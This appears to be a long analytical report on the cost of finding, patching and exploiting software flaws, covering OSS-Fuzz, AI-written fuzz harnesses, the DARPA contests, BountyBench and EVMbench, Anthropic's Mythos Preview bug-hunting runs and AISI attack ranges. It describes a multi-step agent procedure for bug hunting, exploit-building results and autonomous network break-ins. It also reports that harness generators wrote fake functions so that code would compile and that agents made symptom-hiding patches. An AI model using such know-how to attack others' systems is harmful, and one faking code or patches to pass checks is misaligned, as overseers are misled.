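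Google pays for the machines that run OSS-Fuzz and charges the projects nothing. Maintainers still have to look after their harnesses and fix the bugs, as Kilian and Ingram (2026) note in *From Finding to Fixing*. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* divides the cost of fuzzing into a one-time set-up cost, a cost for each iteration and a cost for handling each bug. OSS-Fuzz covers the cost per iteration but leaves projects with much of the other two.

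OSS-Fuzz soon found new bugs in software that others had already fuzzed. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* describes adding these two related image-processing programs to the service in the winter of 2017–18. People had fuzzed and audited both widely, and one experienced tester had said that ImageMagick had no easy fuzzing bugs left. OSS-Fuzz found security issues in each within hours and eventually found more than 425 across the two. It is hard to tell how much of this came from new harnesses and how much from a larger and steadier supply of machines.

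*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects. Sessions usually run once a day and last about 10 minutes by default. The first session found a bug in 36 percent of projects and the second in 20 percent. By the 26th session the share had dropped below 5 percent, and it then stayed around 2.2 percent for more than two thousand sessions.

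The early drop fits Böhme and Falk's law, but the long flat stretch does not. If the number of bugs grew only with the logarithm of running time, well under 1 percent of projects should have found a bug in their thousandth session. Changes to the programs probably explain most of the difference. Shirai and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which recent code changes introduced 77 percent of the bugs that fuzzing found. In their own data, coverage changed in about 80 percent of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 39 percent of the others. New code brings flaws that are still easy to find, so a defender has to keep fuzzing to stay ahead. Shirai and colleagues count every kind of bug equally, and many of the later finds may be minor.

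### What long-fuzzed projects still hid

Some serious flaws survived years of continuous fuzzing. In December 2024 a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media framework that many Linux desktops use to open video files. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing it for seven years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains that GStreamer had only two working harnesses, which together reached about 19 percent of its code. By comparison, the encryption library OpenSSL had 139 harnesses.

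Poppler, which displays PDF files, looked better, with 16 harnesses and about 60 percent coverage. But the Linux document viewers that rely on Poppler also install DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format, and OSS-Fuzz did not include it. A critical flaw there let an attacker take over a computer when its user opened a malicious file. In Exiv2, which handles image metadata, researchers kept finding vulnerabilities after more than three years of fuzzing. GitHub attributes this to a common habit of testing code that reads files but neglecting code that writes them. A few OSS-Fuzz projects failed to build, so nobody was fuzzing them, though their developers may have thought the fuzzing was running.

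In Böhme and Falk's formula, a flaw in code that no harness reaches has zero chance of being found, however many machines are added. Fuzzing with a new harness that reaches the code might find it in minutes.

Full coverage would not catch every bug either. In an example from GitHub, a fuzzer ran a web server function 1,910 times without a crash, although the function divides by zero when one field equals 4,312. Other bugs need inputs or running times far beyond a fuzzer's usual limits. One in libxml2 appears only with a file larger than 2 gigabytes, and one in Poppler took 12 hours to trigger.

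### Harnesses written by language models

Writing a harness takes skill because the harness has to call the library the way a real program would. A harness that breaks the library's rules produces crashes that no attacker could cause. This labor is a large part of the set-up cost, which is why so much code had no harness.

Google began using language models to write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz in August 2023. By November 2024, these harnesses had uncovered 26 new vulnerabilities (Google, *Leveling Up Fuzzing*, 2024) and extended coverage by more than 370,000 lines across 272 projects (The Hacker News, 2024). One vulnerability, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and Google said that no existing human-written harness could have found it. OpenSSL was one of the most heavily fuzzed projects in the service, so the find is good evidence that a new harness can restart bug discovery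 after returns have diminished. The flaw was moderate, with a severity score of 4.3 out of 10.

The bug count from Google's own generator grew slowly, and its *OSS-Fuzz-Gen* page lists 30. Other groups have since found more. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) examined three harness-writing systems. In more than 10 of 56 harnesses, the model had written a fake version of a function to make the code compile, so the fuzzer tested the fake instead of the real function. An improved system found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 11 projects.

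False crashes add to the work of finding bugs. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) tested a harness generator on 23 projects and traced 37 crashes to the libraries and 44 to the harnesses themselves. The generator ranks its targets by how dangerous the code looks, and 70 percent of the real bugs came from the top two ranks. On five projects, 25 additional harnesses from ranks six to ten found no new memory errors. Each new bug therefore seems to take more harnesses to find, at least for a given generator and a fixed 10 hours of fuzzing.

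A tool can also find old bugs by repairing harnesses that never worked properly. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists a low-severity OpenSSL flaw that went unnoticed for 25 years until somebody fixed a broken harness. FuzzingBrain had earlier reported 62 vulnerabilities across 26 projects, mostly by auditing harnesses already in OSS-Fuzz.

By the summer of 2026, a model could set up a whole fuzzing campaign. Trail of Bits, a security firm working with OpenAI, had GPT-5.5-Cyber look for a dangerous class of bugs in zlib, a compression library that people had reviewed thoroughly and that OSS-Fuzz already covered. The firm's *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) reports that the model judged rereading the source code to be a poor use of its budget and instead wrote harnesses for about a dozen entry points. It also built variants of the library to reach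 code that the standard version leaves out.

Its best harness found bugs that appear only when the operating system cannot accept data as fast as zlib tries to write it. The existing harness fed random inputs to the library and did not create that condition. The model also discarded a crash that a real program was very unlikely to cause. Trail of Bits estimates that the same work would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. In July the firm was still reporting the bugs privately, so it did not disclose their number or severity.

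Trail of Bits concludes that attackers get the same saving. Few attackers could previously build a custom fuzzing campaign for each target, which protected software that nobody else was fuzzing either. Now that harnesses take little work to build, the advantage goes to whichever side fuzzes first, and defenders can no longer assume that an obscure library is too much trouble to attack.

### Fuzzers and models side by side

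AI agents that read code do not replace fuzzing, at least on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that executes JavaScript and one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two tools that Google regularly runs on V8. Over six months, Big Sleep, which is based on a language model, found 45 vulnerabilities, and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37. About 25 percent of the specific bugs overlapped. That count tends to understate the overlap, so Groß's team also ran dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, which put the overlap at about 60 percent.

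By either figure, each tool can find many flaws that the other misses. Years of fuzzing V8 had not made it expensive for Big Sleep to find vulnerabilities there, and an attacker with a similar model would have started with the same low costs. A defender who replaced fuzzing with a language model would miss bugs that others could still find by fuzzing. Groß recommends running both.

Kilian and Ingram, who work at Google, say that continuous scanning with the strongest models is too expensive for most open-source projects. Large companies can afford such scans. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) reports that an OpenAI run that found 948 bugs in the Linux kernel cost about $1.2 million. Kilian and Ingram also say that AI scanners often report bugs that are not real. OSS-Fuzz has almost no false positives, because every report comes with an input that makes the program fail.

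AI companies have started to pay for some of this themselves, as Google did with fuzzing. In October 2026 Anthropic offered open-source projects free periodic scans by its strongest models. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says its earlier scans had produced more than 29,000 candidate reports in six months, and its staff had managed to review about 6,000 of them.

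## Competitions in which machines find and fix bugs

Fuzzers find crashes, but people still have to write the fixes. DARPA, the US defense research agency, has run two contests in which machines found and fixed bugs without human help, and researchers have built benchmarks that test attack and repair on the same programs. Common rules make the costs of attack and repair easier to compare. In the results so far, using AI to find an unknown flaw usually costs far more than using it to exploit or patch one that somebody has already described.

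### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Seven machines met in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016. Each ran its own copies of a set of small network services, without their source code. It could attack its rivals' copies and replace its own with patched versions. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring they designed. In each of 96 rounds, a machine's points for a service were

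availability × security × evaluation

The availability score ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched service failed its functional tests or needed over 5 percent more memory or processing time. The security score was 2 if every attack on the service failed and 1 if any succeeded. The evaluation score was 1 plus the share of rivals that the machine had broken into through the same service.

When a machine replaced a service with a patched version, the service scored zero for one round, and rivals could study the new version. For a machine that attacked nobody, an unbroken service earned 2 points a round, so patching it lost 2 points and gained nothing. A service that rivals broke into every round earned only 1 point a round, so a good patch lost 1 point once and gained 1 point in every later round. Rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 services, and Price and colleagues concluded that machines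 would have scored higher by patching only after an attack.

In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) calculated from the raw scores that a machine that did nothing would have come third, with 258,500 points. That score may be slightly too high, because some attacks that failed against patched services might have worked on unpatched ones. It also depends on the penalties the organizers chose. A victim of a break-in lost at most half of a round's points, while a real company can lose far more from stolen records than from an hour offline.

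Mayhem won the Cyber Grand Challenge with 270,042 points, although it sat idle for about the last 30 rounds. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes how the team combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that lead down a chosen path. Fuzzing accounted for 67 percent of the bugs found, often after symbolic execution had reached a promising part of the code. If a patch slowed a service by more than 5 percent, Mayhem could keep the vulnerable version running until it predicted an attack.

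### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025) used real open-source software in C and Java instead of the artificial services of the 2016 contest, and it allowed the machines to use language models. The machines no longer attacked each other. To prove a flaw, they submitted an input that triggered it, usually crashing the program. Such an input is far less than an exploit, so the results can be used to estimate the cost of finding and fixing flaws but not the cost of breaking in.

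Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), many of whom belonged to the winning Team Atlanta, studied the final in *SoK* using the organizers' database and the code of all seven finalists. Each system worked alone for about 143 hours, with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. The organizers planted 63 vulnerabilities in 48 scored tasks built from 24 OSS-Fuzz projects. Sixteen tasks required searching a whole project, and 32 required checking a recent change.

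A patch earned 3 to 6 points and a crashing input earned 1 or 2, depending on speed. Systems also earned up to 1 point for judging whether an automated warning was real. Correctly grouping the evidence about one flaw earned up to 7 points, and grouping it incorrectly could lose as many. A system lost 6 percent of its points on a task if half its submissions were wrong, and 13 percent if 60 percent were wrong.

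DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), in tasks covering 54 million lines of code. In the semifinal a year earlier, the shares found and patched were 37 and 25 percent. DARPA also counted 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, 11 of which the systems patched. Zhang and colleagues later put these counts at 25 found and 12 patched.

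No single system came close to the combined total. The table shows each team's total spending divided by its number of correct patches, based on the spending and submission figures that Zhang and colleagues collected.

| Team | Score | Spending | Correct patches | Share of its patches that were correct | Spending per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | 31 | 84% | $3,300 |
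| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | 19 | 79% | $2,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | 20 | 32% | $1,600 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | 14 | 23% | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | 11 | 100% | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | 3 | 75% | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | 1 | 33% | $7,800 |

Theori had the cheapest patches but submitted about two wrong ones for every correct one. Without the accuracy penalty it would have finished second.

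Breakdowns explain much of the gap between the teams, so the last column of the table partly measures outages. The compiled test programs for Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped the Trail of Bits and Theori systems partway through. Lacrosse's scheduler ran out of memory, and 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a software bug. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that only ran plain fuzzing and a basic patching agent, but ran them reliably, would have placed in the top three.

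### How the finalists used fuzzing and language models

Five of the seven systems ran two kinds of search side by side. The first was ordinary fuzzing, and in most of these systems a language model helped by writing seed files and inputs that got past checks where the fuzzer was stuck. In the second, a model studied the code and wrote an input meant to trigger a flaw, usually by writing a short Python program to generate it. Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish divided the second search between an agent that got the program to reach a suspicious line and one that made it fail there.

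According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), Theori's models had an advantage over ordinary fuzzing on complicated formats, such as web addresses and binary network protocols, because they could work out what a valid input looked like. When a model's input didn't work, the system gave it to the fuzzers, since a small mutation might make it cause a crash.

Zhang and colleagues ran plain fuzzing on the same flaws to see what the models added. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow strict formats. The finalists found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing missed. One of these could be reached only after zlib decompression. A randomly altered file usually fails to decompress, but a model can write the malicious content first and then compress it. Of the 22 flaws, 15 were in tasks that told the system which change to examine, so the models' advantage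 was largest with a hint about where to look.

### What $152 per task pays for

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per competition task. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* gave this as the cost of finding and patching one vulnerability. But *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that DARPA's program manager, Carney, showed at the award ceremony, defines it as the cost per "task success". A crashing input, a patch, a verdict on a warning and a grouping each count as one success.

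Total spending was $359,000, according to the slides, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 each, that implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues counted only about 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and some of those were wrong. DARPA's figure probably includes duplicates, since Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw. Dividing the teams' spending by their 99 correct patches gives about $3,600 per patch, though flaws fixed by several teams are counted once for each team.

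All of these figures cover only computing and model fees during the final. They leave out two years of engineering by seven teams, the organizers' work in preparing every project for testing, and their manual checking of patches after the contest, which *PatchIsland* (2026) notes in describing Team Atlanta's patching system.

Checking a patch can cost more than writing it. Zhang and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code the crashing input and crash report for each of the 63 flaws. For $120 in model fees, it produced 53 patches that passed every automatic test, but only 33 were correct, at a cost of less than $4 each. Identifying the correct patches took a person-week of expert work. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, a 40-hour week would add about $60 to the cost of each correct patch.

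### After the contest

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source and added $1.4 million in prizes for using the technology in critical software. The systems were hard to reuse, however. Georgia Tech (2026), home to part of Team Atlanta, reported in April that they did not fit other projects' infrastructure and that their code lacked long-term maintenance. They had also run on rented clusters at hundreds of dollars per task, more than most volunteer maintainers could pay.

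Georgia Tech researchers built OSS-CRS, a common framework for systems that find and fix bugs. They moved Atlantis, the winning system, into the framework, so it can now run on a laptop within a budget the user sets, either alone or with other finalists' systems. The Open Source Security Foundation accepted OSS-CRS as a sandbox project. Sandbox status brings mentoring and publicity, but it does not show that many maintainers use the framework.

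### BountyBench

BountyBench, a benchmark from May 2025, tests exploitation as well as finding and fixing. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, set up 25 real software systems containing 40 known vulnerabilities, for which the owners had paid bug bounties of $10 to $30,485. Agents had up to three attempts at each of three tasks:

- **Detect:** find a flaw without any hint, and write an exploit that works on the current version but fails on a patched one.
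- **Exploit:** read a full description of one flaw and write an exploit that achieves a stated result.
- **Patch:** read a description of one flaw and change the code so that the researchers' exploit fails while the software still passes its tests.

One of the systems, Lunary, is a platform for AI developers. Its code did not check who owned a project before deleting it, so any user could delete another organization's projects. An agent had to log in as two users and try deleting one user's project from the other's account to detect the bug, but needed only to add one condition to a database query to patch it.

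The table gives results for five of the eight agents. Each cost is the total model fees for that type of task, including failed attempts, divided by the number of successes.

| Agent | Detected | Exploited | Patched | Cost per detection | Cost per exploit | Cost per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% | $35 | $1.15 | $0.58 |
| Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% | $25 | $1.79 | $1.25 |
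| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% | $93 | $1.74 | $2.34 |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% | none found | $13.07 | $21.29 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% | $102 | $2.33 | $2.75 |

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, patched 90 percent of the flaws with the o4-mini model but exploited only 32.5 percent. This gap probably reflects how companies built their products more than any general difference in difficulty between patching and exploiting. The models o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also patched far better than they exploited inside the companies' own products, but inside the researchers' agent they did slightly better at exploiting than at patching. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that Codex CLI and Claude Code patched well because both are coding products with built-in tools for editing files. Codex CLI with o4-mini also refused 11.2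 percent of the time on safety grounds, which may have lowered its exploit score.

The gap between detection and the other two tasks is more consistent. For the four agents that detected anything, a detection cost 20 to 60 times as much as a patch. When the researchers told the agents the general type of flaw, the total bounty value of the flaws detected rose from $9,700 to $18,705.

### Why patching looks easy

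An agent that receives a description of a flaw can skip the search for it, which is the expensive part. A crash report also helps, because it lists the functions that were running when the program failed, and the faulty code is often among them. *Prism* (2026) tested a patching system on 92 vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge. The system fixed 64 of the 71 vulnerabilities for which the code needing repair appeared in that list (90 percent), but only 13 of the other 21 (62 percent).

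The test for success is also less strict for patches than for exploits. Running an exploit shows whether it works, but a patch passes if it stops one known attack and breaks nothing that the tests cover, even though another attack might still get through. Zhang, Ji and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In the experiment on the 63 contest flaws, 38 percent of Claude Code's patches were wrong. If the same share of Codex CLI's patches were wrong, its success rate would fall from 90 to about 56 percent, slightly below Claude Code's rate for exploits. This is only a rough estimate because the two sets of flaws differ.

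Newer models patch better but still make this kind of mistake. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the experiment with ten combinations of models and agents available that February. The best combination correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws, compared with 33 for the 2025 agent. About 20 percent of its patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong.

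Team Atlanta's reviewers read all 630 patches and found 145 that passed the checks but were wrong. The most common fault was a change to the program's normal behavior, such as an added safety check that also skipped later steps. Other patches hid the symptom, for example by enlarging a buffer without correcting the miscalculation that overflowed it. When another agent chose among three agents' patches, the result was usually better than the best single agent's, but it cost about three times as much.

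### Newer tests of attack and repair

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (February 2026) presents a benchmark of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72 percent of the flaws but patched 41.5 percent, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. This ranking is the opposite of Codex CLI's on BountyBench. The best model at detection, Claude Opus 4.6, found 45.6 percent of the flaws.

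These percentages are hard to compare because the patch and exploit tasks use smaller sets of flaws than the detection task, as TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* points out. The auditing firm OpenZeppelin (2026) also found that at least four flaws labeled as severe were not exploitable in practice. The two benchmarks do not establish whether AI is generally better at exploiting or patching flaws. In both, finding flaws is the bottleneck, as EVMbench's developers also concluded, according to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026).

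By November 2026, finding one common kind of flaw had become much cheaper. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) uses crashes that OSS-Fuzz found in real projects. In 60 tasks, a model gets the source code and a working harness but no description of the bug, and has to produce an input that triggers it. In another 56, it gets the crashing input and crash report and has to write a patch. The grader compares how the patched program and the maintainers' fixed version behave on hidden inputs, which is a stricter check than BountyBench's.

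The top model, Wonder, scored 80 percent across both kinds of task at $3.66 per attempt. Even if it patched every flaw, that score means it triggered at least about 60 percent of the flaws that were not described to it. MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75 percent at 5 cents per attempt, a price that hardly limits attackers or defenders. Vals AI counts refusals as failures, so a low score, such as the 41 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, may not mean low ability. The harness also directs the model to one part of the program that contains a known flaw, whereas the code examined in a real search may not contain one.

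### Planted flaws and real ones

Planting flaws lets contest organizers count the misses, because they know how many flaws there are. A language model also cannot have memorized planted flaws from its training data. But they can be easier than natural ones. In the AI Cyber Challenge, 30 of the 63 planted flaws were in code changes of at most 1,407 lines. A few were labeled "flag", as in hacking games, and the correct repair was to delete them. The organizers did not score five projects that lacked harnesses, so no team earned points for the expensive work of writing one.

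The real flaws that the finalists found are better evidence, though there are few of them. In DARPA's first count, the systems patched 11 of 12 real flaws in Java and none of the six in C. Dividing the teams' total spending of $359,000 by the 25 real flaws in the later count gives about $14,400 per flaw. A dedicated search would probably cost less per flaw, because the teams spent much of the money on planted flaws.

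Speed in the contest is also a poor guide to how soon users are safe. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, but for a real flaw, the maintainers still have to review and release the patch before anyone can install it. The organizers began reporting the real flaws to maintainers shortly after the final in August 2025, and in 2026 Zhang and colleagues wrote that this work was still going on.

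## What AI agents spend to find and exploit a flaw

Unlike a contest team, someone searching real software doesn't know whether it contains any flaws and pays for every run that finds nothing, so a finding costs much more than the run that produced it. A working exploit usually costs even more than a finding, although AI models sharply reduced the difference in 2026.

### How an agent hunts for bugs

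Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic's staff searched real programs with the model before announcing it. They used the same simple procedure each time:

1. A researcher puts the program and its source code on a machine that has no internet connection.
2. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet gets a 5.
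3. The researcher starts many copies of the model, each with a different file to focus on, beginning with the highest-rated files. The instruction is about a paragraph long and asks for a security vulnerability.
4. Each copy reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong, and runs the program to test it. It repeats this until it either reports that there is no bug or writes a bug report with steps to reproduce the failure.
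5. Another copy of the model reads the report and judges whether the bug is real and important.

If the copies didn't work on separate files, they might find the same bug hundreds of times. The ranking saves money by putting the most promising files first. Later runs therefore probably find less, so an extra finding at the end of a campaign would cost more than the campaign's average finding.

The fee for a run depends on how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model reads and writes. Pesoli and colleagues give the list price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model, as $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those prices, a hypothetical run that reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 costs $15.

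Checking whether a flaw is real is cheapest for memory errors, because a sanitizer stops the program when one occurs. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found this way, and all of them were real. No such tool exists for logic errors, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. The program runs normally, so somebody has to decide whether its behavior is wrong.

### The OpenBSD campaign

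Carlini and colleagues ran this procedure about a thousand times on OpenBSD, the operating system in which Ozment and Schechter had measured a slow decline in the rate of vulnerability reports. The most serious flaw they found was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responded to ordinary internet connections. The run that found it cost under $50. The whole campaign cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

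Carlini and colleagues report "several dozen" findings but no exact count, so the table shows the cost per finding for three possible counts. Each figure is an upper limit for its count, because the total cost was below $20,000.

| Unit | Number | Cost per unit, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 1,000 | $20 |
| Finding, if there were four dozen | 48 | $417 |
| Finding, if there were three dozen | 36 | $556 |
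| Finding, if there were two dozen | 24 | $833 |
| Most serious flaw | 1 | $20,000 |

The $50 figure would be the price of the flaw only for a buyer who knew in advance which run would succeed. Carlini and colleagues say that it "only makes sense with full hindsight". If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding this flaw, a single run would almost certainly miss it. A thousand runs would find it with a probability of 63 percent, and a 95 percent chance would take about 3,000 runs, or $60,000.

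Dividing the total cost by the number of findings is fair for a defender who wants to fix everything, but it understates the cost of breaking in, because many of the findings are useless to an attacker who wants to get in. Even the most serious OpenBSD flaw would only have let an attacker crash machines, not access them.

The average cost also varies between programs. The OpenAI run on the Linux kernel found 948 bugs for about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per bug. Carlini and colleagues spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg and found several important vulnerabilities. They also found a 16-year-old flaw that every previous fuzzer and human reviewer had missed, though they expected it to be hard to exploit. The maintainers still had to confirm most of the findings, so these averages are not prices per accepted vulnerability.

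### From a flaw to a working exploit

In early 2026, exploiting a browser flaw still cost about ten times as much as finding one, according to Anthropic. The company gave Opus 4.6 flaws that the model had found in Firefox and asked it to write exploits for them. An exploit succeeded only if it could read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two exploits. Both worked only in a test version of the browser without some of its protections, including the sandbox, which limits the damage that a compromised browser can do.

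When Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded in another 29 attempts. They did not publish the cost. If the test had cost ten times as much as it did with Opus 4.6, each working exploit would have cost about $220.

That average hides large differences between flaws. According to Anthropic's technical report on Mythos Preview, quoted in flyingpenguin's very critical blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, almost every successful run used the same two flaws. Without those two, the rate of full success fell from 72.4 percent to 4.4 percent. An attacker needs only one good flaw, so the higher rate still matters, but it is a poor guide to the cost of exploiting a typical flaw. The post also argues that Mythos Preview was no better than an older Anthropic model on the remaining flaws.

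Tests on more varied flaws don't support that broader claim. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two benchmarks that university researchers built with some help from AI companies. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model sees the patch for each flaw and has to build an exploit that works with V8's sandbox turned on. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine for 21 of the flaws. No other model did so with the standard setup, though one succeeded on two flaws with a privately built agent.

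The second benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 known flaws from several kinds of software. With two hours per flaw and the main protections off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 (17 percent) and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The benchmark's developers think only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws can give an attacker control, which would make some of the failures unavoidable.

Carlini and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on known Linux kernel flaws that already had public fixes. From a list of 100, the model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half. One of these exploits took half a day and cost under $1,000. Even if all 40 attempts had cost $1,000 each, the cost per success would have been under $2,000. Exploits in Ablon and Bogart's older collection took a median of 22 days to develop. The comparison is loose because buyers of zero-days demand more reliability than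 is needed in a test, and the two exploits that Anthropic described in detail need a permission that is disabled on most well-secured machines.

The same model failed at harder tasks. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it had found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network but had not exploited any of them remotely. Its only working kernel exploits require the attacker to already have access to an ordinary user's account on the machine. Nearly a dozen of these combined two to four flaws.

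An internal Anthropic test gives a rough idea of how many bugs it takes to get one serious exploit. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. The model caused 595 crashes in the two least serious of five categories and took full control of ten programs. If each run had cost $20, as on OpenBSD, the whole test would have cost about $140,000, or about $235 per minor crash and $14,000 per takeover. Opus 4.6 caused fewer than half as many minor crashes and took over no programs.

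Carlini and colleagues argue that protections that only make an exploit tedious to build may lose much of their value. They were effective largely because skilled people's time is expensive, and a model can do the tedious steps cheaply. Protections that make an exploit impossible unless the attacker has another flaw to use are more likely to last.

### What was new in Mythos Preview

Improvement was clearer in building exploits than in finding bugs, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence up to June. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

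Epoch AI tracked the number of severe vulnerabilities published by 21 large organizations and found that it was 142 percent above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so there was also much more searching for bugs. If spending on searches rose as fast as the number of flaws, the cost per flaw did not fall. Epoch AI found no benchmark of bug-finding in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. Mythos Preview did much better than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's internal test on 7,000 entry points, but that test counts crashes and takeovers and does not measure the cost per flaw.

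Some evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had reportedly scanned their code with several AI tools before they got access to Mythos Preview. The new model then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. But any new tool would also be expected to find little in code that had already been searched so well, so curl is a hard test. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicized, though recognizing a flaw that somebody has already located is much less work than searching an operating system for it.

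Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in bug-finding was that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Both follow partly from its skill at exploitation, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. For example, Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, since a standard protection should have blocked any attack on it. The model found the flaw and wrote an exploit that gave full control of the machine, which showed that the protection did not apply there. Cheaper exploits therefore also make it cheaper for defenders to decide what to fix first.

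### Break-ins on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges to measure how well models carry out the rest of a break-in. These ranges are simulated networks that an agent must attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as a 32-step attack to steal data from a protected internal database.

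The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish the task. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and all the models tested kept making progress as they used more of them. The network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

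*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time the institute used it. The table gives medians from the institute's technical report,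 as reported by Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, a figure that several headlines repeated. All twelve runs succeeded, so there were no failed runs to pay for, whereas the $50 run on OpenBSD came with a large bill for failures. The median run cost of $168 is therefore a fair guide to the cost of one success under the test's conditions. After twelve straight successes, the true success rate could still be as low as about 78 percent, but that would raise the cost per success only to about $215.

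The institute published no dollar cost for The Last Ones, but the token counts allow a rough comparison. Three of ten attempts succeeded, and each attempt used up to 100 million tokens, so a success took at most 333 million tokens on average. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens on a different network, which the institute considers significantly harder.

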